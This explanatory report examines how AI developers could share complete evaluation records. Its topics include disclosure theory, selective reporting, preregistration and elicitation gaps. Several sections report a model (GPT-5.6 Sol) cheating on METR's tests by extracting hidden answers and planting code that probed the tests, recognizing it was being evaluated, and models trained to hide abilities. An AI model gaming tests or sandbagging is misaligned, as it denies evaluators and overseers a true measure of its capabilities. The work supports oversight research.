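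Suppose that the risk of a release is uniform between 0 and 1 and that the group approves any release with an expected risk of 0.4 or less. If the group knew every risk exactly, it would approve 40% of releases. Now suppose that every developer whose release has a risk of 0.8 or less proves only that the risk is at most 0.8. The average risk of these releases is 0.4, so the group approves them all, even though half have a risk above 0.4. A developer whose release has a risk of 0.1 has no reason to disclose more, because its release is approved too.

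The evidence is then worthless to the group. Suppose approving a release with risk r is worth 0.4 − r to the group and refusing is worth zero. The approved releases are worth zero on average, the same as if the group had refused everyone without looking at any evidence. With full disclosure, approved releases would be worth 0.2 each on average.

Adding a middle option, such as approval with restrictions, doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) gives an example with three possible responses, where the seller earns half as much from the middle one as from the best one. In the equivalent case for AI releases, the group would give full approval at an expected risk of 0.25 or less and restricted approval at 0.5 or less. In the best outcome for developers, those with a risk below about 0.31 get full approval, but so do those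 between 0.69 and 0.75, because the very safe developers bring down the average. No company would write that its risk is either low or quite high, but its report could have the same effect if it left out the one test that distinguishes the two.

The same setting also has an equilibrium with full disclosure, and Shishkin and colleagues found that it is the best one for the receiver. Which equilibrium occurs depends on how developers expect the group to treat a vague report. If the group commits to assuming the highest risk each report allows, it treats "at most 0.8" as 0.8 and refuses. A developer with a risk of 0.35 then has to prove that its risk is at most 0.4, but not the exact figure, so it may still be able to keep some details secret.

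This rule is harder to follow than to announce. Suppose a developer proves that its risk is "at most 0.7". If all developers below 0.7 sent that message, their average risk would be 0.35, and approving them would look sensible. Members of the group may also be lenient because they want leniency for their own vague reports later. And a developer may be vague only because the available tests are imprecise. If the best test can't show that a risk is lower than 0.8, the rule blocks a release that may well be safe. I think that drawback is serious but acceptable for a step that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights.

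### When developers choose in secret what to test

So far we have taken the developer's evidence as given, but developers choose what to find out, and competitors don't see those choices. In *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé 2024), a sender secretly chooses what to learn and then reports to a receiver who can verify the report to some degree. As long as the sender can prove news better than what the receiver already believes, it discloses everything it learned, but it still influences the receiver's decision by choosing what not to learn.

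Suppose 100 developers each have a model, and 40 of the models are dangerous, but nobody knows which. The group allows a release if the chance that the model is dangerous is 20% or less. With a perfect test, only the 60 safe models pass, and the group allows 60 releases. If every developer instead uses a weaker test that passes every safe model but catches only 25 of the 40 dangerous ones, 75 models pass, including 15 dangerous ones. That is exactly 20%, so the group allows all 75. Every developer has truthfully disclosed its test and result, but the weaker test raised its chance of approval from 60% to 75%.

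Stricter disclosure rules wouldn't help, because the developers aren't hiding anything. Escudé worked out which rules lead the sender, here a developer, to learn everything. Those rules treat only proof that the model is safe as credible, so a developer has no use for the weak test. Real evaluations never prove safety with certainty, so the nearest practical rule is a minimum strength for each test. If the group accepted only tests that catch 95% of dangerous models, 62 models would pass, of which two would be dangerous. Whether a test catches that many depends heavily on elicitation.

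Verification can also be too weak. Escudé finds that if a developer can't prove anything better than what the group already believes, there is always an equilibrium in which the developer learns nothing and reports nothing, and that this equilibrium is the best one for the developer.

### What rivals add

Developers in a pool are also competitors, and some would welcome a delay to another's release. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and the parties' interests, because skepticism is then enough. Otherwise, competition isn't generally sufficient, though it can help if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. According to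 Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary of a condition from the same work, the truth comes out if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known.

Suppose the developer that proved its risk is at most 0.8 has a rival that wants to stop the release and can prove the risk is at least 0.5. Together the two reports place the risk between 0.5 and 0.8, and the group refuses the release. Nobody in the group has to work out what a vague report implies about the developer that sent it.

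Competition between developers helps bring out evidence only if the rival has evidence of its own. The rival usually knows much less about the model than the developer does, so their opposed interests help little unless the rival or an independent tester can test the model. Developers' interests can also align. If all of them plan to publish weights, none may want the group to learn that publishing weights is more dangerous than it seemed. Competition works best on questions about one company's model, and it may fail completely on questions about a practice that the whole industry profits from.

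### How people read silence in experiments

The theory assumes that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple laboratory game in which senders could disclose private information to receivers. The senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. The receivers were often not skeptical enough about what the senders withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. When asked what they expected receivers to do, the senders were accurate on average, and their expectations were strongly related to how much they withheld. This suggests that they were taking advantage of the receivers' trust.

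In the example with safety scores, suppose the group habitually assumes that silent developers score 0.3. All developers below 0.3 then stay silent, and their average score is 0.15. The group overrates them by a factor of two, and would do so whatever score it assumed, as long as it never learned the hidden scores.

A developer's safety staff would presumably think harder about a missing test result than the participants in a simple game did, but they would get less feedback. Staff who approve a release despite missing evidence may never learn what that evidence would have shown, and if the release does no harm, they are likely to conclude that the omission was innocent. A VoxEU column about this kind of research recommends that policymakers help customers "understand the sound of silence", and competitors may need the same help.

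According to Smith, managers disclose bad news more often than models of voluntary disclosure can explain. He suggests that they may want a reputation for candor or fear lawsuits if they keep quiet. Anthropic's openness with METR about its research speed may be an example. A group could rely on this candor while relations are good, but it would be unwise to depend on it for a release worth billions of dollars.

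### Rules for a shared list of evidence

A group that wants complete evidence should agree on a list of items before anyone has results. For each item, the list should specify the test, how strong it must be, the model version it applies to and the date from which every run counts. This prevents a developer from choosing a convenient test or dropping early results. The group has to revise the list regularly because it will go out of date and can't include dangers that nobody has thought of. Developers should be free to add other evidence, but the group should remember that the developers chose what to add.

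The list should probably cover only evidence about danger. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) shows that the classical argument breaks down when the receiver can use full disclosure against the sender. If a buyer proves how much a product is worth to them, for example, the seller will charge exactly that much. Developers would likewise have good reason to be vague if the group asked how much delay or security spending each of them could bear and then demanded that amount.

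Reporting on every item should be mandatory, even if the entry is only "not tested". If members must also run every test on the list, p rises to 1 and developers can't pass off a low score as an untested item. Mandatory reporting doesn't necessarily cost much more than voluntary reporting. In the example with a disclosure cost of 0.1, 80% of developers disclose voluntarily, at an average cost of 0.08 per developer. Requiring everyone to disclose raises the average to 0.10. The extra cost falls on developers with low scores, whom the group most needs to hear from, and some of them may refuse to join. The group could treat a refusal like a gap in a report, but less confidently, since companies have other reasons to stay out.

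Developers can also create gaps by editing what outside testers write. None of the twelve companies graded in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had committed to letting external evaluators report independently and without suppression. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes a reasonable compromise in which the developer has limited time to point out factual errors and request redactions, but the evaluators keep editorial control.

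The group should also write down in advance how it will read each kind of entry. It could use something like this:

| Entry for an item | How the group reads it |
|---|---|
| A result with its full record | At face value, once someone has checked it |
| A range or limit, such as "at most 0.8" | The worst value in the range |
| "Not tested" | The worst value, until the developer runs the test |
| "Withheld as confidential" | The worst value, unless a reviewer whom the group trusts has seen the result |
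| No entry | The worst value, and a breach of the agreement |

"The worst value" means the worst for that item, not for the release as a whole. If the item is the test on forty practice networks, the group assumes the model can break into all forty, then asks how much damage that could do. Sometimes even the worst result wouldn't change the decision, so the gap doesn't matter.

Developers can agree on these readings much more easily before anyone knows which of them will have the gaps. The agreement could also provide for withheld entries to be opened after a year or two, when most of the secrets in them have lost their value. Members would then learn what earlier gaps had concealed, which is the kind of feedback that receivers in the laboratory needed. A developer tempted to withhold a bad result would also have some reason to expect its competitors to see it eventually.

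## Sharing raw evaluation results

Suppose a developer reports that its model broke into practice networks in 15.9% of its attempts. Even if the figure is accurate, it may depend on choices that competitors would have made differently, such as which attempts to exclude. Competitors can check those choices only if the developer also shares the evaluation record.

### What a complete record contains

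For a test with forty practice networks and ten attempts at each, a complete record would contain:

- the exact version of the model, and whether its refusals and other safeguards were on;
- the forty tasks and the rule for scoring them;
- the settings, such as the instructions to the model, its tools, its time limit, and the "temperature", which controls how much its outputs vary;
- a transcript of each of the 400 attempts, including the model's reasoning, the commands it ran and what came back;
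- the score for each attempt, who or what assigned it, and any later correction;
- the attempts that the developer excluded, with the reason and date for each decision;
- a log of every run that the developer started, including those it abandoned or never reported;
- scores for comparison, such as those of human experts on the same tasks.

Published results usually omit information needed to repeat the test. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered 101,843 results for 5,816 models from public sources. They grouped the results by model, test and scoring rule, and 96.5% of these combinations lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider both reported on the same test, the outsiders provided 16.6% of those settings and the developers none. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party reported a result. Where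 several organizations did, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases.

Most of these are tests of general ability, and the developers may well have kept records of settings they never published. So the figures describe public reporting and are weak evidence of what competitors could get by asking under an agreement.

### How an auditor checks a record

Suppose the developer counted 60 successes in 377 attempts, after excluding 23 because of a server crash. An auditor, who could be a competitor's employee or an independent tester, first adds up the individual scores and confirms that 60 out of 377 is 15.9%. This takes minutes and catches only arithmetic errors.

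The exclusions need more care. The success rate over all 400 attempts is 15% if the 23 missing attempts would all have failed and 21% if they would all have succeeded. If the group has set its threshold at 20%, the excluded attempts could determine whether the rate exceeds it, so the auditor reads all 23 transcripts. A crash should have interrupted every attempt running on that server at the time. If the developer excluded only some of those attempts, the auditor should ask why.

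Reading the other 377 transcripts could take weeks, so the auditor reads a random sample. If the developer graded 5% of the attempts wrongly (19 attempts), a sample of 60 has about a 97% chance of including at least one of them. If it graded only four wrongly, the chance falls to about half. The auditor should draw more of the sample from the failures, because a successful break-in graded as a failure makes the model look less dangerous than it is. The reasons for the failures also matter. If 100 of the 317 failures were refusals, the model succeeded in 60 of the 277 attempts it actually made, or 22%, and the headline score understates how capable it would be for someone who got past the refusals.

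The auditor can then score the same attempts under other rules. For example, an attacker who can try ten times needs only one success. The 60 successes could all be on six networks or spread over all forty. The developer's average is the same either way, but an attacker with ten tries would get into 15% of the networks in the first case and all of them in the second.

Finally, the auditor compares the tests that the developer ran with the tests that it reported. The auditor can't do this from the scores alone, because the record of one run doesn't show whether the developer ran the same test again and got a worse result. The auditor needs the log of all runs and should check it against something the testing team can't easily edit, such as the bills for computing time.

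A dishonest developer could forge transcripts, but forging hundreds that agree with the logs, the bills and a later rerun is much harder than changing one number in a report.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

METR (2026) had to make a difficult scoring decision when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

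GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In others it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it would have to pass. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

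METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, but it also published the results under two other rules:

| How METR counted the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given; beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

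The same transcripts can lead to very different results depending on how cheating is scored. Suppose a model attempts an eight-hour task ten times. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and tries to cheat four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those attempts are dropped and 70% if cheating counts as success. Its time horizon would then appear to be below, exactly or above eight hours, respectively.

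Each rule has a weakness. Counting cheating as failure probably understates what the model can do, because a model that found a shortcut might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. Counting it as success treats stealing the answer as equivalent to doing the work. Dropping the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model, which is why the interval is so wide. The best rule may also depend on which risk a group is worried about. A group worried about automated research learns little from stolen answers, but a group worried about hacking learns that the model has some of the relevant skill, because it found holes in its test environment.

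If OpenAI had run this test itself and sent competitors only the 11.3-hour figure, it would have told the truth. But competitors would have concluded that the model was roughly on a par with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which is how Transformer describes that figure, without knowing that another defensible rule gives a figure six times as high. They can see from METR's three figures how much the rule matters, and with the transcripts they could also decide for themselves which attempts were cheating.

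METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Its conclusion that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art relied instead on other test scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information. It also warns that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

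### Reporting only the most favorable result

Anyone with the transcripts can see the scoring rules, but selective reporting is harder to detect. A developer can run a test several times, or run several tests, and share a genuine and complete record of only the most reassuring run.

Test results vary by chance. If N results are normally distributed around the true value with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of them lies on average at

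N ∫ x φ(x) [1 − Φ(x)]ᴺ⁻¹ dx,

where φ is the density of the normal distribution and Φ its cumulative distribution. This is −0.56 for two results, −1.54 for ten and −2.25 for fifty. A developer that runs a test ten times and reports the lowest score therefore understates the model's ability by about one and a half standard deviations, although each of the ten runs is an honest measurement.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of breaking into each of the forty networks, with one attempt at each. It will break into 12 on average, with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.3 × 0.7), or 2.9. The lowest of ten runs will be between seven and eight on average. If the group blocks the release of any model that breaks into ten or more networks, a developer has a 20% chance of passing if it runs the test once and an 89% chance if it can choose from ten runs.

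A competitor that knows the result is the lowest of ten can correct for the selection by adding 1.54 standard deviations. It can get a better estimate from the records of all ten runs, because the average of the ten results has a standard error of only 0.9 networks. But a competitor that doesn't know the number of runs can't make either correction. As in Dye's model of silence, it can't distinguish a developer that has only one result from a developer that is hiding nine others.

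Selection can be unintentional. A team that reruns a test whenever the score looks suspiciously high, but never when it looks suspiciously low, will produce the same kind of bias while believing it is correcting errors.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selective reporting in AI involves Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena. Its users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the votes determine each model's score. Developers want a high score here, so they gain by reporting only their highest one.

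*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested many private variants of their models and could choose to publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. To see how much chance alone could affect scores, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

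Arena disputed the size of the effect. It pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. It also pointed out that the paper's simulation, which suggested gains of up to 100 points, used an arbitrarily chosen amount of variation. Arena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain disappears as new votes come in. It also denied favoring large companies, saying that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed. Several of the paper's researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies in question. Arena said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025.

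The two sides agree that choosing the best of several noisy scores inflates the reported score, but they disagree about how much. The 95% intervals for the identical copies were about 20 points in each direction, so the standard deviation was about 10. The best of 27 identical copies would therefore score about 20 points too high on average. Meta's variants were presumably not identical, and a company that picks a truly better variant is doing what a leaderboard should encourage, as Arena argued. But this defense applies only if the company releases the variant it tested. In Llama 4's case, the leaderboard listed a version that Meta had customized to appeal to human voters. The organizers said Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025).

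Arena has since changed its rules. Under the policy in its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model tested anonymously has only a preliminary score until enough people have voted on it after its release. A company that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. But companies may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before its test is finished. Singh and colleagues had recommended that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants.

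The fresh votes correct well for chance because the company can't select them. Developers who share tests of dangerous abilities could similarly choose a final version of the model and then rerun the test, agreeing beforehand to count that run whatever the result. This wouldn't reveal what the discarded versions could do, which hardly matters for a leaderboard. But a discarded version that was much better at hacking would suggest that a little more training could bring the ability back.

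### The regulator's files on antidepressants

Drug companies that want to sell a new drug in the United States must report all their mid-stage and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including unpublished ones. Researchers can therefore compare the published results with the full set, as Turner and colleagues did for 12 antidepressants in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008).

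| | FDA's files | Journals |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 51 |
| Positive | 38 (51%) | 48 (94%) |
| Negative or questionable | 36 (49%) | 3 (6%) |

Of the 36 trials that the FDA considered negative or questionable, 22 were never published, and 11 were published in a way that, in the researchers' opinion, conveyed a positive result. Across all the drugs, the effect looked 32% larger in the published trials than in the FDA's data. The researchers could not determine how much of this was due to companies withholding results and how much to journals rejecting them.

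*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* extended the comparison to 105 trials and found ten negative trials that were published as positive, because the articles left out unfavorable outcomes or swapped the main outcome for a secondary one. Nobody could have discovered this from the articles alone. The problem extends beyond depression. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review, found examples of selective reporting for 40 medical conditions.

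Clinical trials had to be registered from 2005, and a 2007 US law required companies to report the results. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) updated the 2008 study by looking at four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The share of negative trials whose publication agreed with the FDA's conclusion had risen from 11% to 47%, and the exaggeration of the average effect had halved. With only 30 trials, the comparison can't show how much of the improvement was due to the new rules.

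Vilazodone, one of the four newer drugs, shows that negative results can still go missing. The FDA had records of seven trials, two positive and five negative, but only the two positive trials were published. The 2022 study lists no public registry number for any of the other five, so a doctor who searched the journals and the registry would have found only successful trials. The FDA had the complete list because it could refuse to approve the drug without it. AI developers have no equivalent obligation to one another, so a group that wants complete records would have to make them a condition of membership or of its consent to a release.

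### Declaring tests in advance

Registration means publicly recording a study before it starts. Researchers usually post their hypotheses, design and planned analysis on a public site with a time stamp, then follow the plan as closely as they can and report any departures (*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, 2023). Readers can then see when a planned study never appeared or its main outcome changed.

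Preregistration works in medicine partly because the data don't exist yet when the researchers register their plans. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, point out that a researcher can try many prompts and settings on an existing language model, find the combination that gives the desired result, and only then "preregister" it. They propose registering the procedure together with a rule for which future models qualify, then running the study on the first qualifying model released.

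The researchers tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models had to identify which of a set of scientific reviews from 2020 were written by AI, although the researchers could assume that none were. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models and recorded which ones produced a false result. In 73.9% of cases, the same combination did not produce the false result on the next model released. For the second task, which compared food diaries, the figure was 72.7%. When the researchers applied the method to themselves and waited for a new model, six of the seven combinations that had produced a false result on the previous model no longer did so.

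An AI developer could do the same with its next model. Before training ends, it would declare which tests it will run on the finished model, what settings and how many attempts it will use, how it will score cheating, when it may exclude an attempt, and what result would change its decision. If the tests are secret, it could deposit the declaration with a trusted third party or use cryptography to prove later that it hasn't changed the text.

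Thomas and colleagues' results probably overstate how well this would work for tests of dangerous abilities. The tricks in their experiment often depended on how a particular model reacted to a particular wording. A developer that wants a low score on a hacking test could use simpler methods that should work on any model, such as setting a short time limit or providing poor tools. A time stamp doesn't help against those, so the group would have to approve the declared settings as well as record them.

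A declaration also doesn't prove that the developer ran no other tests. Hundreds of patients and their doctors know that a clinical trial took place, but a developer may be able to run a hacking test overnight without anyone outside the company knowing. The declaration still helps because it fixes which result counts, and a developer that wants to use a later result instead has to explain why.

Developers will sometimes have good reasons to depart from the plan. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated so often that METR's existing standard rule for cheating mattered far more than usual. If developers keep the declared rule for the main result and publish the alternatives beside it, as METR did, readers can see that nobody chose the rule to suit the outcome.

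### Reporting standards and how developers measure up

Sharing full records is practical among a few developers who have an agreement. The public mostly has to rely on the model reports that developers publish with new models. Researchers have written standards for what these reports should contain.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a set of 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The criteria fall into six groups: the threat the test is relevant to, how the test was built and graded, elicitation, the model's results, comparison with humans or another baseline, and interpretation. Among other things, a developer should state what result would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, how many times it ran the test, and what evidence would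 prove its conclusion wrong. When a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sixteen of the 23 criteria it used were at least partly met for at least one test across the three reports, and eight were fully met. But the best-documented tests in the o3 and Claude reports met only 11 criteria each, and the best-documented in the Gemini report met five. None of the reports gave example questions, full details of elicitation or concrete conditions under which the conclusion would be false.

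The 16 criteria are the more useful finding for competing developers. If one company has already published a type of information, the others will find it hard to argue that they must keep it secret. A group could start by requiring every member to disclose the types of information that any member already publishes.

Readers can learn little from an accurate score without a useful comparison. Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it was somewhat better. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other sources. Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. The humans had taken a harder version of one test, on virology, so that comparison favors the model.

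These three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies could not have been following it, and later reports may be better or worse. The companies were also already among the most open. The same researchers helped write the standard and graded the reports, though they sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams for correction.

*Audit Cards* (2025), a second proposal, asks for six kinds of information about the circumstances of an evaluation: who the evaluators were, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how they were selected and paid, and who reviewed their work. Staufer, Yang and colleagues, who proposed it, scored 20 evaluation reports by developers and outside testers from 2023 to 2025, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account. The average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on describing their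 limitations (1.30) and what they evaluated (1.25), and lowest on access (0.35) and how evaluators were selected and paid (0.15).

To interpret a reassuring result, a competitor needs to know how much access the tester had and what financial ties the tester has to the developer. A tester who had two days with a model and couldn't switch off its refusals may have found nothing dangerous only because of those limits. If the tester's next contract depends on the developer, the tester has a reason not to look very hard.

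### Whether the developer chose the right tests

Both standards grade how well a developer describes its tests, so a developer can get full marks for poor tests. McCaslin and colleagues say explicitly that STREAM does not address the quality of the underlying evaluations. A complete record doesn't guarantee good tests either. An auditor can confirm every score in it and still be misled if the developer ran the wrong test.

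For example, OpenAI's report on o3 includes results from an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, written by the nonprofit SecureBio, in which a model has to solve problems with laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a multiple-choice format with a single right answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, where the model has to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores in the easier format may have reached their ceiling, so a better model could no longer score higher. SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI couldn't have followed it.

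A competitor who had audited the complete record of OpenAI's test would have found two genuine scores of 59% and no mistakes. Rescoring wouldn't have helped, since the models had never answered the harder question. The matching scores were a clue, because two models of different strength rarely get the same score unless the test is too easy or too hard to separate them. But someone had to run a different test to find out that o3 was better at virology.

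In the hacking example, an auditor can see from the task list that all forty practice networks resemble those of small companies and none resembles a hospital's. That is a good reason to ask for more tests. It is harder to notice that the tests leave out a kind of attack neither the developer nor the auditor has thought of.

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its evaluation environment and had substantial awareness of its situation. Transcripts that include the model's reasoning can show that it recognized a test, but not what it would have done if it had believed the task was real. A record of 400 failures also can't show whether better elicitation would have produced a success, so the developer needs separate evidence of how hard it tried to elicit one.

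## Showing how hard a developer tried to elicit dangerous capabilities

A complete and honest record can still mislead if the developer made little effort to elicit the capability. A score of zero on the forty practice networks is much stronger evidence of safety if five engineers spent two months trying to get the model to succeed than if the model had one half-hour attempt at each network.

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test measured and what the model could do with more elicitation. It can't be measured exactly because nobody knows the most a model can do, but testers can measure how much a score rises when they try harder. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI research, argues that a claim about a model's ability that leaves out the elicitation is about "a testing configuration" instead.

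### Repeated attempts

If a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a network on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 40% for 10 attempts and 92% for 50. A developer that tries once will probably record a failure, even though a persistent attacker would almost certainly get in.

If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts, even ten attempts will all fail 60% of the time. A developer needs 59 failures in a row to rule out a 5% success rate with 95% confidence. This need not be expensive. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reports an average cost of around $10 per attempt at its largest budget. At that price, 59 attempts at each of forty networks would cost about $24,000.

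*A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, OpenAI's May 2026 guidance for outside testers, recommends considering the expected cost per success as well as the success rate, because even a low rate is dangerous if attackers can afford repeated attempts. For example, an attacker with a 5% chance per attempt would pay about $200 per successful break-in.

The formula assumes that every network is equally hard for the model. If all the successes are on the same few networks, more attempts won't help the attacker.

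### Measured elicitation gaps

The newest measurements mostly concern how much work a model may do on each attempt. Testers usually limit this with a budget of tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) and added earlier hacking results. They changed three things:

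- Each attempt had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, between ten and a thousand times the usual amount.
- When an attempt grew too long for the model to keep track of, the software replaced the older part with a summary written by the model. This is called compaction.
- The model could submit up to 999 answers instead of one. In half of the runs it learned whether each answer was right, as a hacker usually does.

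UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on software engineering tasks. On difficult academic questions, the gain was about 22% with a limit of 5 million tokens. On medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

The gap was much larger for hacking. UK AISI measured hacking ability with time horizons like METR's, but at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. For the best current models, the horizon rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. With less than 30 million tokens, no model completed a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

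Newer models gained more from larger token budgets than older ones did. For models released over the past year, UK AISI estimated a trend in hacking ability that was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A developer that keeps the same budget will therefore understate its models' abilities by more each year.

These measurements are conservative in that McFadyen and colleagues used simple techniques that work on any benchmark and did not try to maximize each model's performance. But UK AISI cautioned in March that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely, and that METR's results suggested the gains may not extend to all software engineering tasks.

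A model's score also depends on its harness, the software around it, which includes its prompts, tools, memory and rules for retrying. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on its simulated network attacks when the harness used compaction. A tester using a harness without it would have got a lower score from the same model.

Further training can uncover abilities that prompting misses. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter et al. (2025) used models that researchers had trained to hide certain abilities. Prompting was enough to recover these abilities on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task only further training worked. The paper recommends further training wherever possible. Because the models were trained to hide abilities, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary models have hidden ones.

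According to *Frontier Lag*, the testing organization Apollo Research described an "evals gap" in 2024 after observing that models that fail without tools often succeed with better elicitation. UK AISI's explanation of elicitation cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. But small token budgets were reasonable for hacking tests until late 2025, because many models soon got stuck and a larger budget mostly added expense.

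### What a developer can document

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic elicit too little, and share too little for outsiders to tell how much this matters. OpenAI's guidance for outside testers would help with the second problem. OpenAI asks them to report the harness, tools, safeguards, number of attempts, tokens, time and cost, and to call the score a lower bound if it is still rising when the test ends. It calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure". Competitors could ask each other, including OpenAI, for the same information.

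| What the developer documents | How an auditor can check it | How the developer could pad it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | Compare time sheets with dated changes to the test software, and interview the engineers | Assign inexperienced staff, or count hours spent on other work |
| Computing | Compare the bills with the log of runs | Repeat a setup that has already failed |
| Number of attempts | Count the transcripts | Make many attempts that are too short to succeed |
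| Tools and settings | Read transcripts and rerun a sample | List tools that work badly or that the model hardly used |
| Tests of a version without refusals | Count refusals in the transcripts, and compare the two versions on harmless tasks | Use a version that is also less capable |
| Effort on its own headline benchmarks | Compare the settings behind both sets of scores | Leave out some of the work behind the headline scores |

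Staff time and computing are easy to verify but only measure what the developer put in. The scores after each round of work and at each token budget are more informative. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. It also found that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points. At that rate, the model would succeed about 17.5% of the time with 10 million tokens. If the group blocks releases at 20%, a developer that stops at 10 million passes the test, but the auditor can see that the score was still rising.

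A flat curve is more reassuring but can also mislead. McFadyen and colleagues warn that time limits, caps on the number of steps and poor handling of long attempts can all stop a score from rising. A developer can also get a flat curve by trying thirty slightly different wordings of the same prompt. The auditor should look at how the failed attempts ended. If most hit a limit, the model may only have needed more time or steps.

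*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) points out that a developer may train a model for refusal and other goals at once, so a version without refusals may never have existed. The developer then has to make a "helpful-only" model for testing. If this model is worse than the normal one at ordinary programming, the auditor should not trust a low score on hacking. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, and a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents.

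The comparison with headline benchmarks is useful because developers want those scores to be as high as possible. If a company advertises a programming score for which its model had 50 million tokens per task and a carefully tuned harness, but gives the model 2 million tokens and a basic harness for its hacking test, it has to explain why. It could close the gap by putting less effort into the programming score, but that would hurt its sales. The comparison works less well for biology, where a harness built for programming may not help, and a company may reasonably refuse to train a model on dangerous tasks just to match the effort behind its benchmarks.

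These documents can't prove that the engineers were skilled or motivated. An engineer who knows that a high score would delay the launch may stop looking for improvements a little early. The best check is to let outsiders do their own elicitation.

### The incentive not to find out

A developer that must share every result may prefer not to obtain some of them. Economists have studied this problem with sellers who can pay to learn more about what they are selling. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) found that sellers have too much incentive to investigate when disclosure is voluntary, because they can publish good news and hide the bad. Mandatory disclosure was better in his model, where sellers and buyers know equally little at the start.

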